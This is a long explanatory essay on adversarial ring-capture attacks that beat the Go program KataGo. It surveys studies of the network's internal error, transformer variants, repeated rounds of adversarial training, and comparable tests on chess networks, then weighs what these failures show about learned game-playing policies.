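Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside KataGo's network by comparing pairs of positions, one with a closed ring and one with the ring cut or left open. They turned one position into the other by changing the colour of one stone or two adjacent stones, or by moving one stone a single point. The changes did not affect the fate of any group or the best next moves, and they altered the score by at most one point.

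They used three pairs of positions: one constructed by hand, one from a game Pelrine had played against KataGo, and one based on a game by the attacker. In the first two pairs, the ring was doomed, and many versions of KataGo's network evaluated the two positions in each pair very differently. In the third pair, the ring was safe.

At layer 25, the activations for the closed and cut rings were fairly similar. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed strongly across the whole board. The same channels stood out in all three pairs, though more faintly where the ring was safe. As a control, the team moved a stone in a position where the ring was already cut, without closing the ring, and the channels showed no unusual difference.

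The team also compared the network with a later version that had trained on ring positions. Given the same ring, the two versions differed most clearly in the same channels. Their activations were similar up to about layer 11 and diverged sharply from about layer 21, which suggests that the mistake arises in the later layers.

This timing fits Wu's hypothesis. If each layer in this numbering contains two convolutions, a partial total needs about 15 layers to travel once around a ring of 30 stones, so double counting would appear only after that. But many other calculations also finish late in a network, so the timing is only weak evidence for it.

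Wang and colleagues caution that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause, because the two versions of the network already differ in earlier layers. The channels may also carry the network's estimate of who is winning. They change across the whole board at once, and their sign depends on whose turn it is, as expected of such a signal. Closing the ring changes the estimate, so it would change the channels too, whatever caused the error. The control can't rule this out, because the ring is cut in both control positions and there is no reason for the estimate to differ between them.

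Wang and colleagues suggest intervening on the channels but report only comparisons. An intervention would be more informative than a comparison. Researchers could copy the channels from the position with the cut ring into the run with the closed ring, as Jenner and colleagues did with chess positions, and see whether the evaluation improves.

### Networks with less convolution or none

If convolution causes the error, a network without it, such as a transformer, should judge rings better. In the 2023 discussion, Wu wrote that he had no idea whether a transformer would, and that nobody he knew had tried one in Go.

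In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) replaced KataGo's convolutional layers with a 16-layer vision transformer, a design from image recognition in which each layer can carry information directly between any two points. They trained the network only on games against itself, so it could not have copied the weakness from a convolutional program.

With enough search it played about as well as the strongest professionals. *Vision transformer*, a page on the project's website, gives it a rating of 3,877 on a scale for human professionals at 32,768 visits per move. At 65,536 visits, it won two of three games against professionals. It beat the 7-dan Yilun Yang, lost to the 4-dan Ryan Li after going wrong in a complicated corner opening, and won a rematch in which Li had agreed to avoid that opening.

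The cyclic attack still worked. The original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After Tseng and colleagues trained it further against the transformer, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer with his own cyclic attack.

In one of its losses to the retrained attacker, the transformer learned little from the danger during the game. According to *Vision transformer*, the attacker had built its inner group by move 49, and the transformer completed a ring around it on move 248. The transformer captured the inner group on move 255, which might have saved the ring, but the attacker played back into the empty space and built another group there. By move 283 the transformer could no longer save the ring, and the attacker captured it on move 335.

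The experiment by Tseng and colleagues shows that a network can have the weakness without convolution. They conclude that convolution is not the cause, but Wu could still be right about KataGo, since two kinds of network could misjudge rings for different reasons. A transformer also has to work out which stones belong to the same group before it can count their liberties. It might learn to do this by passing information along the stones, but it could learn another way.

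The transformer also had much less training than KataGo (563 days on a V100 graphics processor, compared with more than 15,000), so it had fewer chances to learn about rare positions. Tseng's team leaves open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would solve the problem.

ResTNet, a network by Ju and colleagues that alternates convolutional blocks with transformer blocks, did better in a different test. They compared their full-board version, which had seven convolutional and three transformer blocks, with a network that had ten convolutional blocks. Both learned from a million games between strong human players, not from self-play.

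The team tested the networks on positions with rings, one from each of 24 games the attacker had played against KataGo. Each network first had to predict who would own the ring's stones at the end of the game. It then played 30 games against the attacker from each position, 720 in all.

| Network | Error in predicted ownership | Games lost to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10 convolutional blocks | 2.58 | 70.4% |
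| 7 convolutional and 3 transformer blocks | 1.07 | 23.9% |

The error is the average squared difference between the prediction and the truth, where +1 means Black owns a point and −1 means White does. A confident wrong prediction therefore scores 4, and a network that always predicted 0 (unsure) would score 1. The mixed network scored 1.07, which is no better than always predicting 0. The network may instead have been confidently wrong about roughly a quarter of the points and right about the rest, which would fit the share of games it lost.

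The improvement is large, but the attacker had not trained against either network. Further training raised the attacker's win rate against the pure transformer from 2.5 to 78 percent, even though the transformer used far more search in the second match. The mixed network might be just as vulnerable to an attacker with more training. It was also the stronger player in general. It won 60.9 percent of its games against a set of KataGo networks, compared with 53.6 percent for the convolutional network, so part of its advantage may be unrelated to rings.

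### Too few rings in the training games

Both designs need examples to learn from, and ordinary games provide very few. Wu estimates that large rings that are not already safe for some other reason occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. In top professional play, he says, a notable case comes up only every few years. After KataGo began to practise on ring positions, its network's predictions changed dramatically within two months, which Wu took as further evidence that scarce data contributed to the errors.

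Self-play can make the shortage worse. Suppose a weak ring does appear in one of KataGo's games against itself. The opponent uses the same network, so it also rates the ring as safe and plays elsewhere. The ring survives, and the value network learns from the result that such rings are safe. To correct this error, the network needs games in which the opponent attacks such rings.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause for a similar reason. A program that plays only against an equally strong opponent with the same way of judging positions may have little incentive to explore and may settle on a method that fails badly for rings.

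The convolutional network of Ju and colleagues learned from human games and still lost 70 percent of its games from the ring positions, which suggests that the weakness can arise without self-play. Human games also contain very few large, weak rings, so the lack of examples explains this result better than self-play does.

The attacker's own network is also evidence against blaming convolution alone. It is convolutional and has only 6 blocks, but after training on many games in which it captured rings, it judges them well enough to use them to win. Wang and colleagues still suspect that misjudged rings contributed to some of its losses.

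Scarce data and convolution may also cause the error together. In the discussion with Wu, the team behind the attack asked whether convolution or self-play was at fault, and another participant answered that it could be both. Suppose that a network can't learn the general idea of a ring. After losing to rings in the top left corner, it learns to avoid them there. The attacker then switches to the top right, and as the network learns to avoid rings in that corner, it forgets to avoid them in the first, so the cycle could continue indefinitely.

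A lack of examples is the most likely common cause of the original failures, because the training data contained few weak rings for the KataGo network that the attacker first beat, the transformer and the networks trained on human games. It is probably not the only cause, since Tseng and colleagues found that networks trained against many cyclic attacks still lost to new ones. A network's design probably affects how much it can learn from its examples. Double counting is a plausible explanation of what goes wrong inside a convolutional network, but nobody has observed it directly.

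### Why search inherits the error

Another possible explanation is that the attacker delays the capture so that it lies too far ahead for either the network or the search to detect. Two results support this. The attacker set longer traps when KataGo searched more, and its earlier method, in which the capture was usually only a move away, almost never beat KataGo with search.

But distance can't explain why the network misjudges rings in particular, because cutting a ring corrects the evaluation even when the surrounded group and its liberties stay the same. Distance does help explain why search often fails to correct the mistake.

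A search detects the danger only if it reaches the capture or a position that the network evaluates correctly. While several moves seem equally good, the search divides its visits among them roughly in proportion to their priors. A network that evaluates a ring as safe tends to give low priors to moves that fill the ring's liberties, because those moves would be pointless if the ring were safe.

Suppose White needs three particular moves to capture a black ring, the network gives each a prior of 1 percent, and Black always makes the expected reply. Then only about one walk in 1,000,000 (100 × 100 × 100) reaches the capture. The other walks stop while the ring is still on the board, and if the value network rates those positions as wins for Black, each one makes the ring look safe. If White needed only two such moves, about one walk in 10,000 would reach the capture.

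The search also relies on its current estimate when it considers a move it has never tried. Wang and colleagues give the rule that KataGo uses:

assumed value of an untried move = average value of the current position − β · √(total prior of the moves already tried),

where β is a constant and the values are from the point of view of the player to move. If β is 0.2 and the moves already tried have 81 percent of the prior, the search assumes that an untried move is 0.18 worse than the current position. A move with a prior of 1 percent may then have to wait for several hundred walks before the search tries it once.

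Reaching the capture once is not enough either. Suppose 200 walks through one of Black's moves have returned an average of 0.98 for Black, and the next walk reaches the capture and returns −1. The average falls only to 0.97. The search will now try White's capturing line more often, but it takes almost 200 walks with this result to bring the average down to zero. By then, Black's losing move may have so many visits that the program plays it anyway.

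A program that searches more might lose fewer rings without judging them better, because it builds fewer of them or becomes harder for the attacker to predict. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues tested KataGo on single positions at several levels of search. They used the ten positions that Pelrine had chosen and later the six in which the capture was three moves away.

| Visits | Correct move in the ten positions | Correct move in the six three-move traps |
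|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

Search helps, but it needs a surprising number of visits to look three moves ahead. In the last of the six traps, KataGo still chose the wrong move after a million visits and found the right one only at 2.5 million. With 150 legal moves per turn, there are about 3.4 million three-move sequences, so the network's guidance can't have saved the search much work in that position compared with trying them all.

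In training, the error can also pass back from the search to the network. If the search misses an attack on a ring, the policy network learns to keep giving the attacking moves low priors, and the next search starts from them.

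## Whether more training removes the weakness

If KataGo misjudges rings only because it has seen too few of them, training on more rings should fix the problem, even for kinds it has never seen. But if the network learns each example as a separate pattern, training will protect it only against familiar rings, and an attacker just has to find a new kind. Researchers can test which explanation is right by training a network on rings and then training a new attacker against it.

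### KataGo's own retraining

David Wu began adding positions with rings to KataGo's training in December 2022. At first, according to Tseng and colleagues, 0.08 percent of self-play games started from hand-written positions based on the attacker's strategy. The share rose to a few tenths of a percent as Go players found other kinds of ring. In these games the attack is already under way, so the search is more likely to find the capture, and the value network can learn from the result.

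*Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that after the new training, the May 2023 network, playing without search, won 1,882 of 2,000 games against the original attacker. The network from before this training had lost every such game.

The team then resumed training the attacker, this time against the May 2023 network. After 168 million more training steps, the attacker won 188 of 400 games (47 percent) when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and 7 of 40 (17.5 percent) at 100,000 visits. With only 40 games, the true rate at 100,000 visits could be anywhere from about 7 to 33 percent. The attacker still captured rings, but in the middle of one side instead of in the corner. A human who understood why the corner ring was in danger would be unlikely to fall for the same idea at the side.

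By December 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions for a year. Tseng and colleagues trained another attacker against that month's network, and it won 65 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536. The attacker built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time. The team suspects that KataGo's training had reduced the number of positions that fool it, so the attacker had to play more precisely. Kellin Pelrine found this strategy hard to copy. *Positional adversarial training*, another page from the project, reports that he failed more than 20 times before he used it to beat the network at 512 visits.

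### The gift attack

The December 2023 network also had a weakness unrelated to rings. To encourage exploration, Tseng and colleagues started with an early copy of the original attacker, saved before it relied on rings, and trained it against this network. The attacker learned to win 91 percent of games against the network at 512 visits, although they estimate that the network is superhuman from 64 visits. The attacker's training took 6 percent as much computation as the network's.

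In this attack, KataGo lets its opponent capture two stones for no good reason. Go players call the exchange "sending two, returning one". The made-up position below shows it in the lower left corner. KataGo is White (O) and the attacker is Black (X). The black group has one eye elsewhere and is dead unless it gets another.

```
before       gift         capture

X X O .      X X O .      X X O .
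. O . O      O O . O      . . X O
```

White has no reason to play in the corner but adds a stone there. The two white stones now share a single liberty, and Black captures them by playing on it. The black stone that made the capture also has only one liberty, so White would like to capture it immediately. But this would recreate the board on the left, which superko forbids, so White has to play elsewhere. Black then connects the stone to the group, and the corner point becomes the second eye.

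As in any ko, White can get around the ban by first making a threat Black has to answer. The attack therefore works best when Black's other groups are so solid that White has no large threats.

*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98 percent by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones on move 206, when this was still harmless, and did so repeatedly afterwards. Move 263 gave the attacker's group at the top an eye, so offering two stones once more would save the group. KataGo did this on move 344. It made the same mistake on the left side on move 366 and fell decisively behind.

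The gift makes little sense even without superko, because White gives up two stones to get one back. KataGo's network also receives an input that marks the moves superko forbids, but the recapture becomes illegal only after the gift and the capture, so the network would have to predict the ban when choosing whether to make the gift.

More search largely protects KataGo from this attack. Pelrine used it to beat the network at a single visit, but his attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed because KataGo never offered the stones. Training on rings probably didn't create the weakness, since Wu found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions.

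### A repair and a larger ring

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 visits had fallen from 91 percent to zero, measured over 200 games. The ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent.

Tseng and colleagues then took the attacker that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it further against the May 2024 network. This took the equivalent of 293 days on one V100 graphics processor. The new attacker won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536, using a larger, more elongated ring. It was still improving when the team stopped training it.

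This attacker also won 35 percent of its games at 65,536 visits against the December 2023 network, which it had never trained against. The attacker that had specialized in that network won 27 percent. The weakness to larger rings therefore existed before the February repair, and the added examples had not removed it.

Pelrine found the larger ring easier to use as well. He beat the December network with it at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

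### Nine rounds of defence and attack

KataGo's developers used only a small share of the training games to teach it about rings because they also wanted the program to keep improving at ordinary Go. Tseng and colleagues tested more intensive training. They started with the network and attacker from the original study and trained the defender and the attacker in turn, nine times each.

In each round, the defender played 18 percent of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Once its results stopped improving, the team froze the defender and trained the attacker against it until the attacker won most games at a chosen level of search or reached a limit on computation.

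| Round | Defender's training (GPU-days) | Attacker's training (GPU-days) | The attacker's new method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | small living group inside a ring that has an eye |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | very large group inside the ring |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | – |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | lets the defender invade and cut off a small group |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | as in round 4 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | as in round 4 |
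| 7 | 20 | 491 | inside group with kos, usually two or three |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | inside group with kos, usually one |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | small diamond inside a square ring |

Every defender quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against, winning over 95 percent of games at 256 visits. With at least 16 visits, it could usually beat all the earlier attackers too. But its training data still included games from every earlier round, so these wins don't show that it had learned to handle rings in general. Its win rate also rarely reached 100 percent, even though the attacker's strategy loses to amateurs.

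The ninth attacker then beat the ninth defender. Tseng and colleagues report a win rate of 90 percent. That figure must apply to a defender with fairly little search, since the attacker won 59 percent of games when the defender used 4,096 visits and 42 percent when it used 65,536. All nine attackers used rings. The differences between their methods are subtle to a human, and anyone who knows how to stop one could almost certainly stop the others.

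The team also trained an attacker that had never played the first eight defenders. It started from the same early copy as the gift attacker, made before rings had become the main method, and still learned to use a ring. It won 81 percent of games against the ninth defender at 512 visits, but only 4 percent at 4,096.

This attacker makes the defender build a ring that includes bamboo joints. A bamboo joint, two pairs of stones with a one-point gap between them, is normally a strong connection because if the opponent plays in the gap, the owner can connect at the point beside it. The attacker surrounds the ring and then threatens to cut a joint. The defender connects, which fills the ring's last spare liberty, and the attacker captures the ring on the next move. The defender could have saved the ring by capturing any of several attacking stones in atari.

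### What defence added to the cost of attack

Since no known program plays perfectly, the best sign of progress would be that attacks take more compute to find. The table gives the total compute used to train each of the main ring attackers, including training inherited from earlier attackers, and how much of it was used in the latest step.

| Network attacked | Total cost (GPU-days) | Latest step (GPU-days) | Wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with more search |
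|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022, no ring practice | 2,223 | 2,223 | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 3,378 | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 4,476 | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 3,671 | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds | 7,337 | 1,005 | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |

Ring practice made KataGo harder to beat. The later attackers inherited more training and still won less often, especially when KataGo used large searches. But anyone who already has an old attacker can adapt it with much less training than it took to create, and the adaptation that needed the least training came after KataGo's longest period of practice. The training totals include detours, so a direct attack might need less.

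At low levels of search, the nine rounds of training don't seem to have increased the compute needed to train a winning attacker. The attacker that used bamboo joints was winning over 60 percent of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days of training. The original attacker took longer to learn to beat KataGo, even though KataGo had not yet practiced against rings.

Expressing an attacker's computation as a percentage of the defender's can make the attack seem to have taken less computation than it did. The ninth attacker's 7,337 GPU-days are 26 percent of the defender's 28,296, and the bamboo-joint attacker's 1,401 are 5 percent. But 21,681 of the defender's GPU-days went into KataGo's training before the nine rounds began, and most of the rest went into training the attackers that the defender practised against. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days and training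 the defenders took 282, so finding new attacks took about 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them.

The defensive training also made the network weaker in ordinary play. With 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo network won 66 percent of its games against the ninth defender, a difference of about 115 Elo points.

A failed attack is only weak evidence that a defence works. The attackers in rounds 5, 6 and 8 did badly against their own defenders once the defenders used 16 visits or more. If the experiment had stopped after round 8, that round's defender might have looked fairly safe. The ninth attacker beat all of these defenders, even at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weaker attackers had settled on a poor method and kept refining it. The original attacker had also made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a method that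 worked against deep search. For the same reason, the bamboo-joint attacker's 4 percent win rate at 4,096 visits doesn't show that further training would have failed.

### How many examples would be enough

Neither simple prediction fully fits these results. KataGo learned more than the exact positions it practised on, because training on a set of hand-written positions protected it in whole games against the original attacker. But attackers could beat it again by moving the ring, enlarging it or changing the stones inside, and none of these changes would trouble an amateur who had understood the trap.

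Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program. Stopping a known attack takes little compute, so they suggest looking for faster ways to find new ones. They also suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while someone attacks it.

Wu is more doubtful. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview, he says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved". Whether a ring survives can depend on how many liberties each group has, which liberties the groups share, the size of their eyes, and any kos between them. Three or four groups may be involved at once. These details can combine in so many ways that some combinations will always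 be missing from the training games.

Wu gives an example in which even counting liberties correctly would not be enough. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent holds two or more of them, the eye is normally false, because the owner will eventually have to fill it to keep the surrounding stones connected. In a ring, those stones may also be connected around the other side, so two eyes that look false can keep the group alive. This shape is called a two-headed dragon. Humans also find it confusing at first, but Wu says they usually learn it quickly once someone explains it.

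The disagreement is about whether the remaining variants are few enough to cover. The December 2023 attacker's narrow method suggested that KataGo was running out of weaknesses, but the larger ring then beat the same network more often at high search. So far, the evidence favours Wu. The nine rounds were a limited test, though, because they added 256 million training steps to a network that had already trained for 11.8 billion, an increase of about 2 percent. A network trained on many kinds of ring from the start might learn a more general rule, but Tseng and colleagues did not try this.

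### KataGo in 2026

KataGo has changed considerably since these attacks. In April 2026, a contributor called hzy and the company ZhiziGo introduced a large new series of networks, and in July the strongest network with a reliable rating on KataGo's training site came from that series. On 29 July, KataGo's developers released version 1.17.0, the first official version to support transformers, which they describe as stronger and more efficient than all earlier networks. The first transformers joined the public training run on 25 August.

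The announcements include no tests of these networks against attackers trained to beat them. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, when a larger and stronger series was just becoming available. They left that series out because their software would have needed extra work to run it.

The new networks' higher ratings don't show whether the weakness remains, because they come from about two million games between KataGo's own networks. The switch to transformers isn't reason enough to expect a fix, since the transformer that Tseng and colleagues built also lost to rings. But the new networks are stronger than that one, and if they trained on the public run's games, they have had more than three years of ring positions to learn from. The attack on the May 2024 network took 293 GPU-days starting from an existing attacker, so a first test of the new networks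 need not take a lot of compute.

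## What the failures prove about learned policies

People have drawn several conclusions from KataGo's losses to amateurs, and all of them go further than the games justify, some much further than others. Some people concluded that KataGo has no grasp of basic Go concepts, or that it can't look ahead. Others concluded that no network can come close to optimal play. Still others thought the losses meant little, because every player has weak spots.

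### Missing concepts

The argument that KataGo lacks basic concepts goes like this:

1. A player who grasped what a group and a liberty are would see that the opponent is about to capture the ring.
2. KataGo does not see this.
3. KataGo therefore has no grasp of groups and liberties, only a proxy, meaning a substitute rule that usually gives the same answer.

In *David beats Go-liath*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gave a more cautious version after Kellin Pelrine won 14 of 15 games. He had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or relied on huge amounts of data, and how it would cope with strange styles of play. He pointed out that "deep" in "deep learning" refers to the number of layers in a network, not to conceptual depth. KataGo reached a superhuman rating while misjudging rings, so Marcus is right that strong play doesn't prove understanding, though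 it doesn't follow that a loss proves a lack of it.

A player can understand the concepts behind a capture and still miss it, so a missed capture doesn't prove that the player lacks those concepts. Beginners learn what groups and liberties are in a few minutes but overlook captures for months, because they can't yet work out who will win a fight. KataGo even receives the correct liberty count as an input for any group with three liberties or fewer, and it still misjudged some rings with that few liberties.

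David Wu's edited positions are better evidence of what the network learned than the games are. When he cut a ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, KataGo's misjudgement disappeared. The general rule for capturing races does not depend on whether the surrounding stones form a loop, so the network must use a rule that differs from the correct one, at least for large rings.

Wu described these edits in the comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. The post's writer had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors had learned liberties and live groups robustly, because Go has few concepts and these are central. They now saw the rings as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that some concepts fit the world so well that any capable learner will arrive at them. One commenter agreed, because KataGo seemed to have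 learned a concept that matches liberties almost everywhere in normal play but is not the same. Another thought that KataGo had almost learned the right concept but had not made it robust.

Wu compared two rules that fit ordinary training games. One counts the different empty points next to a group. The other adds up partial totals from stone to stone, which is easier to compute but goes wrong around large loops. Wu noted that programmers make the same mistake when they write code that works on branching structures but fails on loops. If he is right, ordinary games provided almost no training signal favoring the correct rule.

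A player can grasp a concept to a degree, so the commenters' question of whether KataGo has one may not have a yes-or-no answer. According to a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, the networks learn "heuristics on top of heuristics" that nearly always work, and probably track something fuzzier than literal liberties. A single blind spot doesn't show that a player lacks a concept, because strong human players can be confused by their first two-headed dragon and still understand what an eye is.

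It is more useful to ask where a player's judgement is reliable. KataGo judges the safety of groups very well in ordinary games but badly when the groups form large rings. The post describes two possibilities. KataGo may have one or two bugs that training can remove, or new exploits may keep appearing however many its developers fix. The attacks that succeeded after retraining suggest the second, although nearly all of them still used rings.

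### Chess networks in unusual positions

Two studies of chess networks show how far learned skill at a game extends beyond the training data. In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of 270 million weights to copy the best moves of the engine Stockfish. They first removed from the training data every position in which a player had more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. These positions arise only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. The network played without search and could choose illegal moves.

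| Positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Starting positions with shuffled pieces | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 2–4 white rooks and 3–15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network had clearly learned more than a list of familiar positions. It did almost as well on the unfamiliar puzzles as on ordinary ones, and it usually made legal moves even on boards full of knights. The quality of its moves is harder to judge. Unlike a puzzle, which has only one good move, a position where a player has three queens may have a dozen, so some disagreement with Stockfish is harmless. On the boards full of knights, however, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8 percent of the time.

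In whole games against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network finished third of six in ordinary chess and fifth in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces. The difference was smaller on the website Lichess, where the network was rated above 48.5 percent of players in ordinary chess and 42.9 percent in Chess960. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that shuffling also deprives humans of their memorized openings, while Stockfish searches for moves the same way in both games. A network's rating can therefore fail to reveal a weakness that its opponents share.

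Balogh and Jelasity (2026) looked for failures more aggressively in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 smaller networks to continue games given as lists of moves. Half also had to predict the board position during training. An adversary then played White against each network. On each turn, it chose the legal move that led the network to give the highest probability to an illegal reply.

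None of the 24 networks always replied legally, although those with the most training data made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 percent of the time on test games. One network trained on 16 million human games made an illegal move in 11 percent of games against an opponent playing random legal moves, and in about 39 percent against the adversary. When each game began with 60 random moves, these figures rose to about 50 and 86 percent.

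The rates in the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the networks differ in size and inputs. But the random opponent and the adversary faced the same network, and the difference between their results shows how much a test can miss when its positions aren't chosen to cause errors. Someone who had tested KataGo on randomly chosen odd positions might have found little wrong with it.

A mistake alone doesn't show whether a network lacks the relevant information or fails to use it. Balogh and Jelasity also trained a probe to read the board from the same network's activations, then had an adversary try to make the probe fail. About 80 percent of the illegal moves this adversary provoked were illegal even on the board the probe decoded. The activations often contained enough information to rule out the move, but the network played it anyway.

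### Missing lookahead

The losses can also seem to show that KataGo doesn't look ahead:

1. A player who looked ahead would see the capture coming in time to prevent it.
2. KataGo does not see it in time.
3. KataGo therefore does not look ahead.

KataGo was searching in most of the games that made the attack famous, in some of them through ten million positions per move, so a lack of search can't explain its losses. A search that can't examine every continuation may look far ahead along the wrong ones, and KataGo's did because it relied on a network that rated the ring of stones as safe. In slides for a conference talk, Tseng, Pelrine and colleagues concluded that superhuman performance and planning are not enough to make a program robust.

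In *The weakness of AI Go programs*, the programmer Bram Cohen explains the failure by separating tactics, which players handle by looking ahead, from judgement of the whole position. He suggests that the program rates the position as good and keeps playing elsewhere until it loses the region. On this explanation, poor judgement causes the mistake by misdirecting the search.

A narrower argument would concern only the network, playing without search:

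1. If the network represented the capturing moves, it would defend the ring.
2. It does not defend the ring.
3. In these positions, therefore, it does not represent the capturing moves.

This narrower argument is more plausible, but a network can represent the right line and still play something else, as Leela Chess Zero's network did in the puzzles where its last layers overrode the solution. In the games Wang and colleagues sampled, the capture came an average of six to eight moves after KataGo's last chance to win. The evidence of lookahead in the chess network is weak at about that distance, so a Go network could look ahead as well as the chess network does and still miss the capture. Even if the argument worked, it would apply only to rings, not to other fights.

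The lost games are not enough to determine whether the network can look ahead. To test this, researchers would need pairs of positions in which the capture is equally close, say three moves away, but the ring is closed in one and cut in the other. They could then look for the capturing moves in the network's activations and change those activations to see whether its choice of move changes. If they found an effect only when the ring was cut, the network can look ahead but fails to do so on rings. If they found no effect in either position, it probably evaluates both by rules of thumb.

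### Whether good approximation is impossible

A more ambitious argument treats KataGo's failures as a limit on every network:

1. KataGo's networks are among the best anyone has trained for Go, and they depart from optimal play in some positions.
2. If the best networks so far make such mistakes, so will every network that training could produce.
3. No learnable network can therefore approximate the optimal move function.

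The games show that KataGo's networks make these mistakes, but they provide little support for broader claims about learned policies. Researchers have tested only a few designs, and most of the networks had trained on hardly any large, weak rings. The attacker's network, though much smaller than KataGo's, learned to judge rings well enough to win with them.

Ordinary self-play also does very little to correct the error. Wu estimates that a large, weak ring appears in fewer than one in a thousand games. If a network lost every such game, its win rate against an equal opponent would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than one Elo point. A flaw with so little effect on normal play can survive a very long training run even if it is possible to remove.

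The repeated attacks after retraining are better evidence for a general limit, because developers were by then trying to remove the weakness. But even the most intensive of those experiments added just 2 percent or so to the network's training, so they show only that this repair method failed at that scale.

The conclusion also depends on what "approximate" means. If it means losing very little value on average in ordinary games, KataGo may already do it, though nobody can measure this exactly. If it means making no serious mistake in any position, KataGo fails, but that doesn't show that every other network would fail too.

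Balogh and Jelasity point out that, even for simple formal languages, no method can learn from examples alone to generate every valid sequence and no invalid ones. Under reasonable assumptions, a method can in theory learn to generate only valid sequences if it does not have to cover them all. Playing Go is more like this easier task, because a player needs one good move in each position, not all of them. This is only an analogy, since the learning-theory results concern valid sequences and not optimal moves. But it shows that an impossibility result can stop applying when the learner needs only one acceptable answer.

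### Weak spots that every player has

Some people think the losses show very little about KataGo in particular:

1. Every player with limited time and memory makes mistakes in some positions.
2. An opponent who can study a fixed player for long enough will find those positions.
3. KataGo's losses therefore show only that it is a limited player, like any human champion.

The LessWrong post *Human beats SOTA Go AI by learning an adversarial policy*, by contrast, treated Pelrine's wins as some evidence that deep learning lacks something important. It expressed doubt that anyone could find a trick that beats a professional and that another human could learn fairly easily. A commenter replied that a program might find one if it could play the same professional millions of times, traveling back in time after each game. The program might discover a blind spot that the professional had never noticed,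 and an amateur could study the results.

Nobody has tested a human the way KataGo was tested. The attacker trained on about a million games, which at three hours each would take a human more than 340 years of nonstop play. A human would also remember earlier losses, while KataGo's network stayed the same throughout. We therefore can't rule out hidden weaknesses in human champions, and every limited player almost certainly has some.

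KataGo's weakness may not be of the same kind. One difference is that people found it easily. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread on a Go forum, Wu, writing as lightvector, recalled testing other programs when the weakness to rings first came to light in about 2020 or 2021, at least a year before anyone published the attack. Adam Gleave, a member of the team behind the attack, told Marcus that they had first built by hand a position that KataGo totally misjudged, and that finding an attack afterwards "wasn't that hard". People had found the blind spot without the million games, which taught the attacker to steer a whole game into such a position.

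The strategy is also simple. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* gives it as a short recipe, although a player still needs good basic skills to follow it. Pelrine, an amateur, won with it even after giving the program nine handicap stones.

Strong humans have no known weakness like this. On the post about Pelrine, another commenter, who plays at about amateur 3 dan, thought that no human beyond the beginner stage would be confused in the way the programs are. A human with 21 liberties in a simple race against 20 knows the result without reading 40 moves, because the side with more liberties wins. The commenter suspected that the programs can't find fully correct versions of such "theorems".

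The closest human parallel the commenters offered was chess preparation, in which a player memorizes inferior moves that lead a particular opponent into trouble. In a recent example from professional Go, Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that KataGo's second move in the first game of the July 2026 match was one that humans rarely play. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made his month of preparation useless. He still stayed ahead until he tried to split White's groups on move 103, and he won the next two games. The odd move unsettled him, but it did not make him beatable by a player of novice strength.

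So the deflationary reply is right that we should have expected some weakness, but it doesn't explain why this one is so basic. A weakness that only another champion could exploit would have been much less surprising.

### What "superhuman" should mean

The LessWrong post originally described Go as "un-solved". Readers objected that a game is solved only when someone has worked out its result under perfect play, and nobody had done that for Go. The writer then changed the title to say that there are probably no superhuman Go programs.

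One commenter still found this misleading, because a computer had found the winning strategy and humans only carried it out. The writer answered that if a player used a computer to find a flaw in chess champion Magnus Carlsen's favourite opening and then beat him with it, people would say the player had beaten Carlsen. The commenter replied that it would be less clear who had won if the computer had trained on millions of games against a simulated Carlsen.

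The writer has the better case on this point, because Pelrine had no computer help during his games and had to apply a general idea to positions he had never seen. He won those games regardless of how he learned the idea, though how he learned it does affect how impressive the wins are.

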